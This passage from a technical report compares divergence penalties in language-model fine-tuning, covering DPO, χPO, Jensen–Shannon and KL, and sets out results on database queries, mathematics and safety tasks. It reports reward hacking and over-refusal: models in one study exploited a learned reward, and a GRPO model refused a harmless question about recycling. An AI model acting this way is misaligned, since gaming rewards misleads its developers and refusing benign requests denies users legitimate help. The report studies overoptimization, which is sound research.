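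This suggests that the Jensen–Shannon penalty would not prevent displacement. When both responses have become much rarer than under the reference, log(2u/(1 + u)) is almost exactly log u + log 2. The log 2 cancels from the margin, which leaves the DPO loss. Before that point, raising the preferred response's probability increases the margin less under Jensen–Shannon than under DPO.

χPO also approaches DPO when both responses are rare, because u becomes negligible beside log u. But it gives more credit for raising the preferred response before that happens, which could keep the pair from falling in the first place. None of these experiments measures displacement under Jensen–Shannon, so that part remains a prediction from the loss.

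### Rewards that a program can check

When a program checks each answer, developers usually want training to make rare high-scoring responses common. *The Choice of Divergence* compared penalties in this setting, partly by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. It applied forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties only to problems that the starting model already solved in at least six of eight attempts, and it gave no reward on those problems. On the harder problems, it used a reward without a penalty. The experiment therefore tests how well a penalty preserves existing skills, but gives little evidence about whether a bounded penalty helps a policy reach rare correct answers.

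The main comparison uses a weight of 0.01 for reverse KL and up to 0.2 for Jensen–Shannon. It defines Jensen–Shannon divergence as half the value used in this report, so a Jensen–Shannon weight of 0.04 would match the reverse KL penalty near the reference. The closest run used 0.05. The model from that run answered 61.3% of new questions like those in training correctly, against 60.0% for the reverse KL model. On a separate test with databases from other fields, it answered 75.3% correctly, against 71.0% for reverse KL.

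The larger effect was on skills outside the training task. After training on database queries, the models attempted mathematics problems, with 8 to 64 tries at each. The starting model solved an average of 60.4% of the problems at least once, compared with 60.2% after training with Jensen–Shannon and 61.0% with forward KL. The average fell to 52.4% after training without a penalty and to 48.5% with reverse KL. But the Jensen–Shannon and forward KL runs also divided the problems into two groups, so the shape of the penalty may not explain why these skills were preserved.

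The way the study estimates its penalties also limits their effect. Before training, the starting model writes one response to each of the easier problems, and the main version of the method then averages f(u) over these stored responses. A response with reference probability 10⁻⁹ will almost certainly not be among them. If the policy gives that response half the time, the true Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.43, but the stored responses account for only 0.08. This estimate reflects the probability that ordinary responses have lost but omits the rare response's gain. An infinite slope at infinity wouldn't help, because the rare response would still be missing from the average.

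A version that also samples from the trained policy avoids this problem but needs more computation. At a weight of 0.2, it scored 62.4% on the main test, compared with 62.8% for the stored-response version. The similar scores suggest that shifts of probability onto very rare responses had little effect in these runs.

*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses an f-divergence to measure the distance between responses with above-average rewards and those with below-average rewards, and training increases that distance. The divergence does not penalise departures from the reference. In the paper's theory, the policy ends up with only above-average responses whether the divergence is bounded or not, so the results are at most indirect evidence about penalties.

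The six divergences tested on mathematics problems all gave similar accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with each one answered 72.3% to 72.7% of a set of school-level problems correctly, compared with 71.7% for ordinary GRPO.

Haldar and colleagues' safety experiments used a learned reward instead, and models clearly exploited it. For example, a GRPO model refused to explain how recycling could reduce someone's carbon footprint. They combined measures of safety and general ability into a score out of 100. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the score was 54.6 with chi-squared, 46.1 with Jensen–Shannon and 37.0 with total variation. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, all three scored about 27, and squared Hellinger did best with 35.0. The results show no consistent ranking of bounded and unbounded divergences.

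### Separating shape from strength

Most of these comparisons change both the strength and the shape of the penalty. The table shows how strongly each method resists small changes compared with reverse KL or DPO in the same experiment.

| Comparison | Relative strength near the reference |
|---|---|
| χPO and DPO, both summarization tests | 2 times as strong |
| Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL, image generation | half as strong |
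| Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL, f-DPO at equal β | half as strong |
| Jensen–Shannon at 0.05 and reverse KL at 0.01, database queries | 1.25 times as strong |
| SquaredPO and DPO, summarization | equal |

Only the last two nearly match. In the database experiment, the methods also apply their penalties to different problems. SquaredPO's penalty matches DPO's for small changes but becomes far stronger once a response has lost much of its probability.

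The evidence is therefore better for chi-squared than for any bounded penalty. In two summarization tests, scored by a judge separate from the training loss, DPO's quality fell sharply with longer training, while χPO's fell much less or not at all. The evidence on bounded penalties comes mainly from settings with little sign of overoptimization. The image study comes closest to the relevant test because it trains a model on a learned reward with a Jensen–Shannon penalty and scores the results with other measures. But it compares only one setting of each penalty, and its other measures are also learned models that may share the reward's errors.

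With total variation, Jensen–Shannon or forward KL, the theory predicts that the policy will shift suddenly onto overrated responses as the penalty weight falls below a threshold, provided that training can reach those responses. None of the experiments described here varies the weight of a bounded penalty finely enough to show whether this happens. A more informative experiment would train policies under each penalty at a wide range of weights and track both the learned reward and a "gold" reward, using the method of Gao and colleagues, in which a larger reward model stands in for true quality.
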